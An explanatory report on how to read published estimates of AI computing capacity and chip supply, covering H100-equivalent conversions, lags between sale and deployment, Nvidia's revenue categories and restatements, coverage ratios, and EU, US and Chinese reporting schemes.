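# How Complete Are Published Figures on AI Computing Power and Chip Supply?

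## What a compute or chip supply figure counts

AI chips are processors for training or running AI models. Nvidia, the largest seller, calls its chips GPUs. Google designs the TPU, Amazon the Trainium and Huawei the Ascend. Data centers hold thousands of these chips, and the chips' combined computing capacity, usually called "compute", limits how large a model a developer can train and how many people it can serve. Companies, governments and research groups publish figures on how many AI chips exist, who has them and how much capacity is running.

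Most of the figures are estimates. Chip companies do not consistently disclose what they sell, so Epoch AI, the research group whose databases supply much of the public evidence, works from earnings reports, analysts' estimates and news coverage. The resulting figures can be accurate and still leave a lot out. For example, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That may well be right, but it excludes chips smuggled into China past American export controls and all the chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad, so it understates how much compute Chinese developers can use.

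### From the factory to the running model

A chip changes hands several times before anyone uses it, and someone can count it at each handover. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes almost all of the most advanced chips, first produces the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the calculating. The die is then packaged with stacks of fast memory. Epoch AI's figures on chip components assume that each chip uses its share of a silicon wafer 12 weeks before it is sold, and its packaging and memory 8 weeks before. The figures include every chip, whether shipped, in the designer's finished stock or only partly built.

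Nvidia and its rivals record revenue when they deliver chips to their immediate customer, according to the notes to Epoch AI's ownership data. That customer may be a company that assembles servers, which must build the server and ship it to the buyer, who needs further weeks or months to install it. Epoch AI allows one quarter between sale and operation in its data center estimates. A sales figure therefore includes chips that have not yet been installed, but omits those the designer still holds.

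An invented designer shows how far the totals drift apart. Suppose that TSMC makes dies for 100,000 of its chips every month, starting in January. Round the lags above to whole months, and allow one month for a chip to get from the assembler to the buyer. On December 31 the counts are:

| Stage | Chips |
|---|---|
| Logic die made | 1,200,000 |
| Packaged with memory | 1,100,000 |
| Sold to a server maker | 900,000 |
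| Delivered to the buyer | 800,000 |
| Running in a data center | 600,000 |
| Busy at a given moment, if 55% of running chips are | 330,000 |

Each row is a correct count of how many chips there are. In the real market, the gaps between counts also depend on growth. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the peak capacity of all AI chips ever sold grew by a factor of 2.6 in the year to mid-2026. At that pace, a three-month lag between sale and operation is enough to make the total capacity sold about 27% larger than the total running. Sales figures also stop at the last published accounts. In the fall of 2026, Nvidia had begun to ship its new Rubin chips, but Epoch AI found no Rubin sales in the company's latest results, which ran only to July.

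The bottom row is the hardest to estimate. In the second part of *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a two-part analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, Nick Corvino tries to work backward from use. He estimates that China's AI services need the equivalent of 237,000 Nvidia H100 chips running continuously. At 55% utilization, that takes 431,000 installed chips, and training adds another 128,000. Corvino then assumes that only a fifth of the Chinese fleet is operating at any moment, with the rest in reserve, in transit or not fully online, which gives a total of 2.8 million. His range for that share is 10% to 30%, which would put the fleet between 1.9 and 5.6 million.

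### Chips, H100-equivalents, megawatts and dollars

A count of chips is easy to misread, since one chip can do several times the work of another. China received 18% of the world's AI chips by number between 2022 and June 2026 but less than 10% of the computing power, according to Epoch AI data cited in Banyan Hill's investment newsletter, *Chart of the Week*. What counts as one chip also varies. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put shipments of the company's then-current Blackwell generation at 6 million GPUs. Each Blackwell chip contains two dies and Huang was counting dies, so Epoch AI reads the figure as 3 million chips. Nvidia's "GB200" is a unit of two GPUs, and a GB200 NVL72 server holds 72 GPUs.

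To add unlike chips together, analysts convert them to H100-equivalents (H100e), after the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024. The formula compares peak ratings for 8-bit operations, a low-precision arithmetic common in AI work:

H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's 1.979 × 10¹⁵)

Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so one million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. Chip counts and H100e totals can also grow at different rates. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, or 2 million H100e. Epoch estimates that the number of chips rose about 65% from the previous quarter, while their total capacity doubled. Nvidia's data sheets normally give a rating "with sparsity", a mode that skips part of the arithmetic, and this rating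 is double the rate that applies to most uses. Dividing a chip's sparse rating by the H100's ordinary rating therefore doubles the chip's H100e figure.

A power figure depends on how much of the data center it covers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put a stock of more than 15 million H100e at over 10 gigawatts (GW) for the chips alone. Other computing equipment adds roughly 74%, a factor Epoch derives from one of Nvidia's servers, bringing IT power to about 17 GW. Cooling and other building loads multiply that by 1.2 to 1.4, for a total of 21 to 24 GW. These figures are all capacities, and Epoch estimates that average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance.

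Megawatts also don't convert to H100e at a fixed rate. OpenAI has disclosed its capacity in units of power, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts about 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 into 103,000 H100e, and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 into 1.74 million. The rate rose from roughly 500 H100e per megawatt to 900. Applying the 2023 rate to the 2025 figure would understate computing capacity by over 40%.

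Dollars are the least precise of the four units. A budget of $10 billion buys 400,000 H100s at the $25,000 per chip that Huang's public figures imply, but about 290,000 at the $34,000 per chip that SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, estimated in 2023 for a complete server. A whole data center costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power in Epoch's model, including $12 billion for construction, land and utilities. Five American technology companies spent $230 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). Converting that total into a number of chips requires first subtracting the cost of the buildings and of whatever the companies bought for purposes other than AI.

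### What a peak rating does not show

H100e is based on chip specifications, and Epoch itself calls it an "imperfect proxy" for performance. It does not account for how much memory a chip has, how fast the chip can read that memory, how quickly chips exchange data, or how good the software is.

The choice of measure can make a large difference. In November 2026 Epoch published a second measure, the Inference Performance Index, which estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when a model works as an agent. The test case has 262,000 tokens (fragments of words) of earlier text in memory and about 1,000 new ones per request. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) that one GB300, a late Blackwell chip, is worth eight of Nvidia's older H200s on this index, a much wider gap than their peak ratings suggest. Blackwell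 chips made up half of the world's peak capacity in mid-2026 and about 73% of its capacity on the index. Total capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year on the index, compared with 2.6-fold in peak operations.

But the index is also a calculation, and when Epoch checked it against a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered about half the predicted throughput. H100e remains the usual unit because anyone can work it out from a data sheet. It is good enough for adding up a stock of chips but poor for comparing what two different fleets can do.

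### Owner, user and location

The company that owns a chip may not be the one that uses it, and the chip may be in another country. Epoch's ownership data attribute a rented chip to the cloud company that rents it out. On that basis, five American hyperscalers, the largest operators of data centers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), owned over 70% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI owned very little, yet on Epoch's median estimate it used more than any other developer. Adding the compute OpenAI uses to the compute Microsoft owns would count some chips twice. Hyperscalers also rent chips. Meta, for example, rents from Google and from CoreWeave, one of the newer "neoclouds" that mainly rent out AI chips. The ownership figures are approximate, because Epoch does not apply strict legal criteria and may attribute chips to one company that holds them jointly with investors.

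China's share of world compute depends on whether a figure counts by owner, location or user. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of world compute at the end of 2025. Epoch's customs-based estimate, which counts by location, gives China about 10% of the compute supplied since 2022, including chips that China makes itself. The two figures also differ in period and method, so the gap between them does not measure the effect of any one difference. Neither figure counts compute by who uses it. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that about a fifth of China's compute supply in November 2026 came from chips in other countries.

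### Completeness, correctness and the coverage ratio

A statement is complete if it includes everything that belongs in it, and correct if what it includes is real and accurately measured. Meeting one standard is little evidence of meeting the other. For example, inspectors could find every chip on a register exactly where it should be and still learn nothing about unregistered chips.

The coverage ratio measures how complete a source is. It is the capacity the source records divided by an independent estimate of the total, in the same unit and at the same date. Suppose a country's register lists 400,000 chips in June 2026, each with half the rating of an H100, and an independent estimate puts the country's total at 1 million H100e. The register then records 200,000 H100e, so it covers 20% of the total. Dividing 400,000 chips by 1 million H100e, without converting the units, would give 40%.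 Converting correctly but using the previous year's total of 500,000 H100e would also give 40%. With both mistakes, the register would seem to cover 80%. False entries also inflate the ratio. If a quarter of the listed chips do not exist, true coverage is 15%.

Published work sometimes pairs a coverage percentage with the wrong total. The 13 sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100e delivered by late 2025, a share Epoch gave as about 15%. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) applies that 15% to "20.2 million frontier AI chips", which is a later total and is measured in H100e, not chips. The matching coverage figure is 26%, from *Largest AI Data Center* (Cottier, 2026), which divides the 5.2 million H100e running at known sites in March 2026 by sales through December 2025 to allow for the deployment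 lag. The mismatch made coverage look lower than it was.

By December 3, 2026, Epoch's estimate of its own coverage had risen to 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The numerator and denominator of that fraction are not fully independent, because when Epoch does not know which chips a site holds, it infers them from its ownership data, which build on the same sales estimates used to calculate the total.

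### Who relies on the figures

The most important omission for export-control officials is compute that Chinese companies obtain outside official sales, by smuggling chips or renting capacity abroad. A US rule that took effect in November 2026 requires a license to supply chips to foreign data centers that give Chinese companies more than roughly 760 H100s' worth of capacity. The supply-side half of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that any judgment of whether the controls work is a guess without a credible total for China's compute.

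An energy planner who starts from chip power misses about half of the load, and a list of known large sites also leaves out many data centers under 100 megawatts. Investors should worry more about chips that have left the seller's books without reaching anyone who will run them, because sales to server makers can run ahead of demand. (Epoch advises against using its ownership data for financial analysis.)

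Designers of international agreements have the least room for error. Koopmanschap and Barten note that undetected chips can break an agreement directly if their combined compute exceeds its threshold. An inventory that covered 95% of 20 million H100e would satisfy most investors, but it would miss a million H100e, a little less than Epoch thinks Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

### Five things to establish

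A reader needs to know a figure's stage, unit, date, boundary and source before relying on it. For example, the market research firm IDC reported that sellers shipped 2.008 million AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, according to *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*, a Reuters story carried by The Standard.

1. The stage is shipment. Some of these chips were probably still in warehouses or unfinished servers at the end of June.
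2. The unit is chips. The total adds 678,000 from Nvidia to 572,000 from Huawei as if they were alike, and since IDC did not name the Nvidia models, nobody can convert it to H100e with confidence.
3. The date is a period, January to June. The figure is a flow of new chips, and comparing it with a stock such as the ownership total for the end of 2025 would be a mistake.
4. The boundary, meaning whose chips count, is partly open. Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad fall outside it. IDC did not specify whether smuggled B200s and B300s fall inside.
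5. The source is IDC alone, however many newspapers print the number. The same goes for Epoch's data, which Koopmanschap and Barten, Understanding AI and staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) all use. The Federal Reserve staff treat the Chinese part of those data as a lower bound.

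## Reading what companies publish

Companies write their accounts for investors, so they report dollar figures in detail but say little about chips. A company's other disclosures depend mainly on its place in the market.

| Kind of company | Usually publishes | Usually withholds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designers | Revenue by product line and customer group | Units sold, prices, most customers' names | Nvidia's data-center revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter to October 2026 |
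| Hyperscalers | Total capital spending | How much goes to AI, and to which chips | Five companies spent $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Neoclouds | Power capacity, sometimes chip counts | A full breakdown by chip model | CoreWeave states its capacity in units of power |
| AI developers | An occasional total in power or chips | The hardware behind each model | OpenAI's capacity was 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 |

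A few chip designers have disclosed volumes, though not as a regular series. Amazon has given a figure for its Trainium2 chip, and the Chinese designer Cambricon reported how many units it made and sold in its 2025 annual report, but only as a total across all its product lines, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia's chief executive has also given running totals for two generations of chips.

### What data-center revenue includes

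Nvidia's accounts matter most because it sells the most AI chips. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter ended October 25, 2026, including $107.6 billion from its data-center business. Nvidia calls this the third quarter of fiscal year 2027, so readers have to convert its fiscal quarters to calendar dates before comparing its figures with other companies' figures.

Nvidia's data-center revenue covers networking equipment, such as cables and switches, and what the company calls "compute". Compute is mostly GPUs, but it also includes general-purpose processors (CPUs), software, Nvidia's cloud service and some of the links between chips. Epoch AI estimates that software and cloud made up $2 billion of roughly $100 billion in compute revenue in 2024. Nvidia also sells some GPUs inside complete servers, at a price that includes the other parts. Based on a 2023 article, Epoch estimates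 that these other parts made up less than 10% of data-center revenue.

Compute's share of Nvidia's data-center revenue varies. It was 75% in the fiscal year to January 2023 and 89% two years later. By the quarter to April 2026 it had fallen to 80%, with compute at $60 billion and networking at $15 billion, according to a transcript of Nvidia's earnings call on Futu. Data-center revenue grew 92% that quarter from a year earlier, but compute revenue grew only 77%, because networking revenue nearly tripled. Using data-center revenue growth to estimate growth in chip sales would have given a figure 15 percentage points too high, even before allowing for changes in chip prices.

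Nvidia also divides its revenue into "Compute & Networking" and "Graphics". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that Compute & Networking brought in $106 billion in the October quarter. That is close to, but not the same as, the data-center total, and much larger than data-center compute revenue. Nvidia now sells its Vera CPU as a standalone product and expects CPU revenue to more than double in fiscal 2028. An analyst who divides all compute revenue by the price of a GPU will count those CPUs as GPUs.

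### When a sale enters the accounts

Nvidia records sales on delivery to its immediate customers, who may not be the companies that run the chips. Nvidia's *Segment Information* lists distributors, server manufacturers and system integrators among these "direct customers", along with cloud companies and AI developers that buy for themselves. Three direct customers accounted for 14%, 11% and 11% of Nvidia's revenue in the October 2026 quarter, according to Libnanews' *Nvidia* (2026). More than three companies may run the chips in those sales, since several operators could buy through the same server maker.

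Suppose a server maker takes delivery of 10,000 GPUs on October 20 and ships the finished servers to a hyperscaler in late November. Nvidia counts the chips in the quarter that ends in October. The hyperscaler includes them in its capital spending for the last quarter of the year, but its running capacity doesn't rise until it switches the servers on in January. All of these records are right, but an analyst who compares Nvidia's sales with the hyperscaler's purchases up to the end of October will find 10,000 chips missing on the buyer's side.

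The delay may be short for the largest customers. Nvidia's first Rubin revenue, nearly $20 billion, came in the October quarter. Nvidia said that its hyperscale partners put the new systems into production in about a month, half the time the previous generation took. This is Nvidia's own account of its largest customers, and smaller buyers may well take longer.

A company can record a sale before the customer has paid. In its filing for the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia (2026) reported that customers owed it $63.1 billion, or about 60 days of sales. According to Epoch, Nvidia also rents back some of the chips it has sold to other companies, and its cloud service runs mostly on these chips.

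Revenue by country has the same weakness, because Nvidia assigns revenue to the country where the customer has its headquarters. Many server makers are Taiwanese, and Nvidia estimates that 76% of its data-center revenue from Taiwan-based customers in fiscal 2026 came from end customers in the United States and Europe. Revenue assigned to Taiwan is therefore a poor guide to how many chips are in Taiwan.

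Readers could also misread Nvidia's next set of results, because the quarter has 14 weeks instead of 13. Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion for the quarter to January 2027, excluding data-center compute sales to China, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka rüzgarı sürüyor* (2026). That would be 12% more than in the October quarter, but only about 4% more per week.

### Half of revenue, but whose?

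For years Nvidia has said that about half of its data-center revenue comes from a few very large customers, but its term for them has changed. In 2024 it called them "cloud service providers", then "large cloud service providers", and in early 2026 "hyperscalers". Epoch AI takes the first two terms to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Meta buys chips on a similar scale but isn't a large cloud provider, so only "hyperscalers" includes it.

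In May 2026 Nvidia replaced this loose commentary with two fixed categories and restated earlier quarters to match. Nvidia (2026) defined "hyperscale" as the public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies, and put all other data-center customers in "AI Clouds, Industrial and Enterprise" (ACIE). Three months later it moved one company from ACIE to hyperscale, citing a change in that company's business model, and restated the history again. The last two columns below show hyperscale's share of data-center revenue, calculated from Nvidia's May and August releases respectively.

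| Quarter to | Nvidia's original wording | Share stated then | Hyperscale share, May 2026 version | Hyperscale share, August 2026 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Cloud service providers | Roughly 45% | 40% | 51% |
| January 2025 | Large cloud service providers | About 50% | 54% | 56% |
| April 2025 | Large cloud service providers | Just under 50% | 45% | 57% |
| July 2025 | Large cloud service providers | About 50% | 58% | 59% |
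| October 2025 | None | None | 59% | 69% |
| January 2026 | Hyperscalers | Slightly over 50% | 54% | 68% |
| April 2026 | Hyperscale | 50% | 50% | 57% |
| July 2026 | Hyperscale | 55% | Not available | 55% |

By January 2026, Nvidia's dependence on its largest customers had recently fallen, but the stated shares up to then made it look steady or slightly rising. The "about 50%" of mid-2025 left out Meta, while the later "slightly over 50%" included it. Epoch calculated in April 2026 that adding Meta would raise the earlier share to around 60%, so the later one was a drop. Nvidia's May figures support this, with a decline from 59% to 54% in that one quarter.

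Mixing the two restated versions produces a different mistake. The May figure for the quarter to January 2026 is 54%, and the August figure for the quarter to July 2026 is 55%, which looks like no change at all. In the August version alone, the share fell by 13 points over those six months. (It was 56% in the October quarter.)

Even Epoch's reading doesn't fit every quarter. If hyperscale means the large cloud providers plus Meta, its share should never be lower than that of the cloud providers alone. But for the quarter to April 2025, Nvidia originally put the large cloud providers at just under 50%, and in May 2026 it put hyperscale at 45%. The quarter to July 2024 has the same problem. The August figures don't, so perhaps the company that Nvidia later moved used to count as a cloud provider. Either way, the phrases can't always have meant exactly the companies Epoch supposes.

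Nvidia has not identified the company (Benzinga, 2026), but subtracting one release's hyperscale column from the other's puts its purchases at $8.4 billion in the quarter to January 2026 and $5.2 billion in the next. Gene Munster of Deepwater Asset Management believes the company is SpaceX, according to Asianet Newsable's *SPCX Stock Rises Overnight*. SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI and now earns money by hosting other companies' computing, Leong (2026) reports in *NVIDIA Wins Exclusive SpaceX Pact For Space-Based AI Servers*. That would fit a change of business model. However, Munster put SpaceX at about 3% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to April, while the subtraction gives more than 6%, so either his estimate was much too low or the company is not SpaceX.

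Jensen Huang said that the new categories would help investors understand the business, while Gizmodo described them as an attempt to prove that Nvidia's revenue was diversifying. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, did use them that way in August, when she answered talk of an AI bubble by citing growth outside the hyperscalers, as Fortune (2026) reports. The August reclassification weakened this case. ACIE revenue grew 138% in a year and hyperscale revenue 101%, but Munster calculates that without the move the rates would have been 160% and 83%. Neither set of figures shows how diverse the users of Nvidia's chips are, because ACIE includes neoclouds, and some of their capacity goes to hyperscalers such as Meta.

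### What capital spending leaves open

Hyperscalers don't break down their capital spending by chip, and their figures aren't comparable between companies. Amazon spends the most, but a large minority goes to warehouses and other retail infrastructure. Google spent about $90 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI attributes $12–13 billion of that to Google's own TPU chips, not counting the data centers that house them. Oracle leases its data centers and says that the "vast majority" of its capital spending is on computing equipment, so it probably gets more chips per dollar of capital spending than Meta does.

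Microsoft's and Meta's figures are easier to interpret because both companies rely mainly on Nvidia. Epoch started from analysts' estimates that Meta accounted for about 11% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a smaller part of Meta's capital spending than the year before, which seems unlikely because AI was driving the growth in that spending. Epoch therefore raised Meta's share to about 13% and left Microsoft's at 21%.

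This is a plausibility check and can't determine the exact share. When Epoch instead estimated Nvidia purchases directly from capital spending, it got about 11% for Meta and 18% for Microsoft. Nvidia's data-center revenue was $194 billion in fiscal 2026, so the three-percentage-point difference for Microsoft amounts to nearly $6 billion.

Percentages from different analysts may also have different denominators. Bloomberg's analysts attributed 41% of Nvidia's total revenue, including gaming, to Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google in early 2025. The same purchases come to about 47% of data-center revenue, which is closer to Nvidia's own "about 50%". Bloomberg's and Nvidia's figures still cover different companies, since Bloomberg's includes Meta and leaves out Oracle.

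### A plan from Meta and a total from Tesla

In January 2024 Meta said that it would buy 340,000 of Nvidia's Hopper GPUs (the generation that includes the H100) that year and end the year with computing power equal to 600,000 of them. The 600,000 figure was a plan, and it included other chips converted into H100-equivalents, but people sometimes repeat it as the number of H100s Meta owned. Meta never confirmed that it reached the goal.

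Outside evidence on whether Meta met its target is mixed. Omdia, a market research firm, estimated in late 2024 that Meta bought 224,000 Hoppers that year, a third fewer than planned. If the rest of the plan held, Meta would have ended the year with about 484,000 H100-equivalents. But Epoch estimates total Hopper sales in 2024 at about 2.7 million, and Meta's 11% share of Nvidia's data-center revenue would correspond to roughly 300,000 of them. Neither estimate is precise enough to show whether Meta missed the target, or by how much. The statement is therefore best recorded as an intention, dated January 2024. Orders are also best recorded as intentions. Google had reportedly ordered 400,000 GB200s by August 2024, but Epoch notes that buyers canceled or postponed at least some GB200 orders after the server racks overheated.

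Tesla's figure of 120,000 H100-equivalents for September 2025 is an actual total, not a planned one, but Tesla did not explain how it converted its chips. The figure could represent 120,000 H100s, or 48,000 newer chips with 2.5 times an H100's peak rating. If someone had divided the newer chips' "sparse" rating by the H100's ordinary one, each chip would count as five H100s instead of 2.5. In that case, 24,000 chips would produce the same figure, and the correct total would be 60,000 H100-equivalents. There is no particular reason to think Tesla made this mistake, but without the chip models and the formula, an outsider can't rule it out or safely add Tesla's total to one that uses another method.

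### How much AI developers disclose

Developers could fill some of these gaps by stating what hardware they use, but many don't. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) examined the 4,000 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models that anyone can download. The researchers' software searched each model's description page, code and research paper for signs of the chips used in training. Strong evidence, such as a reference to Nvidia's CUDA software, could be enough on its own, and a language model judged cases where the evidence was weaker.

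The researchers could find no sign of which chips were used for at least 40% of the models. They linked 1,581 of the 3,876 models in the final count, or 41%, to Nvidia chips, far more than to any other maker's.

These results probably make disclosure look better than it is. A reference to CUDA shows that the code can run on Nvidia chips, but not necessarily that the developer trained on them. More importantly, the study recorded the make of chip but not how many chips a developer used or for how long, so a model could count as disclosed and still be of no help in estimating total compute. The study also counts each model once, whatever its size, so the 40% is not a share of the world's training compute.

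The gaps are systematic, and counting disclosures would understate the use of Huawei's chips. Many news reports have said that DeepSeek trains on Huawei's Ascend chips, but DeepSeek does not mention this in its model descriptions or technical reports. Among the notable developers, the researchers found documented use of Ascend chips only at Zhipu AI. Some of the missing information exists only in Chinese-language announcements.

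Companies that keep their models closed disclose no more. Epoch's database lists the training hardware for 38% of notable closed models, and Ríos and colleagues point out that the share whose developers reported it themselves must be lower. OpenAI and Anthropic have public links to Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips, but neither discloses which chips trained which model or how much of its computing comes from each supplier.

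After Hugging Face published the study, Nvidia agreed to buy the company. Nvidia's chips dominate the results, so any repeat of the study could come from a subsidiary with a stake in the subject.

### Reasons for withholding

The usual reasons for not publishing more are commercial secrecy and security. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, accept that commercial sensitivity can justify showing some information only to auditors or governments. They suggest that companies tell governments in confidence how they divide their compute among different uses, perhaps with only industry-wide totals published.

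Companies sometimes have good reasons for secrecy. If Nvidia published unit sales and revenue for every product, anyone could calculate each product's average price, and customers would use it to bargain. An AI developer that revealed how much compute goes to training its next model would help its rivals guess its plans. These arguments are much weaker for old figures and broad totals. Cambricon publishes its unit sales, and outsiders could already work out an average price for Nvidia's Hopper generation from the totals Huang gave.

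Security is a good reason to withhold a data center's layout or network details, but a poor reason to withhold a company-wide total that names no site. A foreign government might still find that total useful.

Neither reason explains Meta's silence very well, either. Meta was willing to tell its competitors in advance how much compute it wanted, and by December 2026 its total for the end of 2024 is nearly two years old. It may have had nothing to gain from an update. Companies tend to publish such numbers when the numbers make them look good, so a missing update is weak evidence that the news was disappointing, but not evidence of how many chips Meta had.

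## Reading government figures and reporting rules

Governments can order companies to answer questions, which no research group can do. So far they have mostly asked about electricity. None of the schemes in the table below has produced a public count of AI chips. (Customs records and the US government's estimate of Huawei's output do concern chips, but they cover trade and production, not installed capacity.)

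| Scheme | Legal basis | Threshold | Unit | Status and response | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data-center database | Energy Efficiency Directive, 2023 | 500 kW of installed IT power | Mainly energy and water | In force; about 36% of eligible sites reported in the first round | Aggregates |
| US data-center survey, Form EIA-872 | Notice under the Paperwork Reduction Act | 1 MW of IT design capacity | Energy | Proposed in November 2026, to run in 2027 | Aggregates |
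| US reports on data-center load | Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, 2026 | Not yet clear | Electricity | Signed December 3, 2026; no results yet | Not yet clear |
| US reports on computing clusters | Executive Order 14110, 2023 | 10²⁰ operations per second | Operations per second | Revoked in January 2025 | Nothing |
| China's national total | Not given with the total | Not given with the total | Operations per second | 1,590 exaFLOPS of AI capacity at the end of 2025 | National total |

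### The European database

The EU's scheme is the furthest along. Operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power must report every year to a European database or through a national platform, according to EUDCA, the European data-center operators' association. The first reports covered 2023 and were due in September 2024, and later ones are due by May 15 for the previous year. Operators give figures on energy, sustainability, IT equipment and data traffic, but not the models or numbers of their AI chips. Epoch AI's OpenAI figures imply 900 H100e per megawatt for 2025, so a site full of AI chips would reach the threshold with only about 450 H100e.

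Only about 770 facilities, or 36% of those eligible, took part in the first round of reporting, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*. The share of capacity covered could be very different. If the largest operators reported and the small ones didn't, the reports might cover well over half of Europe's IT power. The 36% figure is also uncertain because the number of eligible sites, a little over 2,000, is an estimate.

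The scheme's secrecy rules are hard to reconcile with its purpose. The European Commission (2025) justified the reporting duty by citing the lack of actual consumption data in public debate, and the directive requires member states to make operators publish their energy data, except for trade secrets. But Delegated Regulation 2024/1364, which sets out the details, treats everything an individual data center reports as commercially confidential. The Commission publishes aggregated data on a dashboard, but nobody outside government can look up a single site. It is debatable whether this blanket rule is compatible with the directive, which made secrecy the exception.

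The Commission planned to add a rating scheme in the second quarter of 2026, along with work on minimum performance standards. The draft label does not address the efficiency of the IT equipment, according to Uptime Institute's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026). Two sites could therefore earn the same rating with very different chips.

### American electricity surveys

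The United States has no official count of how much electricity its data centers use. The usual figure, 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, is a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimate that excludes cryptocurrency mining, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026). The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, has been trying for years to replace such estimates.

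The U.S. Energy Information Administration (EIA) first tested a survey of data centers' energy use on 50 buildings as part of its 2018 survey of commercial buildings. EIA's *2018 CBECS Data Center Pilot Results* (2021) concluded that the agency couldn't publish valid statistics without industry cooperation and a good "frame", a list of all the buildings from which to draw a sample. In 2024 the agency used emergency powers to survey cryptocurrency miners, but stopped after two companies sued and called the survey rushed and invasive, according to CNA's *US will roll out pilot surveys to track energy use*.

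The agency has moved more slowly since then. In March 2026 it identified 196 companies with data centers in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC, and asked each to volunteer information on at least one site (EIA, 2026). In an April letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, the agency's administrator, Tristan Abbey, wrote that the results of these first pilots would not be official statistics. He added that EIA planned a second set of pilots in at least three more states, followed by a mandatory national survey. EIA expected to finish both sets of pilots by the end of September (EIA, 2026).

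On November 27, EIA proposed the national survey, Form EIA-872. It would cover every data center with an IT design capacity of at least one megawatt, and EIA expects 1,400 responses a year, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). A federal confidentiality law would allow EIA to publish only aggregates. The notice leaves open whether responses will be mandatory, despite what Abbey told Warren, and does not list the questions. The public can comment until January 26, 2027, so the details could still change.

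A second route opened a week later, on December 3, when President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, as CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects* reports. The law requires EIA to add computing sites to Form 861, its annual survey of electric utilities, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026). If utilities report the electricity they deliver to data centers, EIA can check operators' answers against a separate record. 商傳媒 also reports that federal regulators have approved a proposal for utilities to list customers of 50 megawatts or more in a registry of large loads.

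The new law's definitions are broad. According to Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026), a "data center entity" in the Senate bill included sites for AI, cloud computing and cryptocurrency mining, but not computers that only support a factory or office. Other parts of the bill used different definitions, one with a 20-megawatt threshold and one with none, so official totals under the same law may not cover the same sites.

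### From electricity to chips

Even a perfect energy report says little about chips. Suppose a data center reports using 100 gigawatt-hours in a year.

- Its average draw is 100,000 megawatt-hours divided by 8,760 hours, or 11.4 megawatts.
- If cooling and other building loads multiply the computing load by 1.3, the computing equipment draws 8.8 megawatts on average.
- If that average is 60–80% of capacity, the site has between 11 and 14.6 megawatts of IT power.
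- At 500 to 900 H100e per megawatt, the range between OpenAI's 2023 and 2025 fleets, it holds between 5,500 and 13,200 H100e.

The highest estimate is 2.4 times the lowest, and all of the estimates hold only if the site runs nothing but AI chips. If it hosts bank records and email instead, the correct figure is close to zero.

The same problem affects regional totals. The EU had 12 gigawatts of data-center capacity in 2025, according to Energy Connects' *EU sets energy standards for data centres amid soaring power demand*. At 900 H100e per megawatt, that would be 10.8 million H100e, more than half of all the AI compute that chip companies had sold worldwide by the end of that year. American companies own most of the world's AI chips and keep many of them in the United States, so this total can't be right, and most of the EU's capacity must be ordinary servers.

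### China's national total

China publishes its totals in operations per second, which are much closer to H100e than kilowatt-hours are, but the totals include more than AI computing. The National Data Administration, which oversees the country's data policy, put China's computing power at 280 exaFLOPS (one exaFLOPS is 10¹⁸ operations per second) at the end of 2024. Only 90 exaFLOPS of that was "intelligent" computing, the official term for AI capacity, and the rest was general-purpose servers and supercomputers. The published total was therefore about three times the AI capacity.

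A reader's comment below ChinaTalk's supply-side estimate cites a speech on the agency's website that put AI compute at 1,590,000 petaFLOPS (1,590 exaFLOPS) at the end of 2025. That would be almost 18 times the 90 exaFLOPS of a year before. World capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, so a change in the unit is a much better explanation than a building boom. A chip's rating depends heavily on the precision of the arithmetic, and a total in 16-bit operations will be several times larger than a total for the same chips in 32-bit operations.

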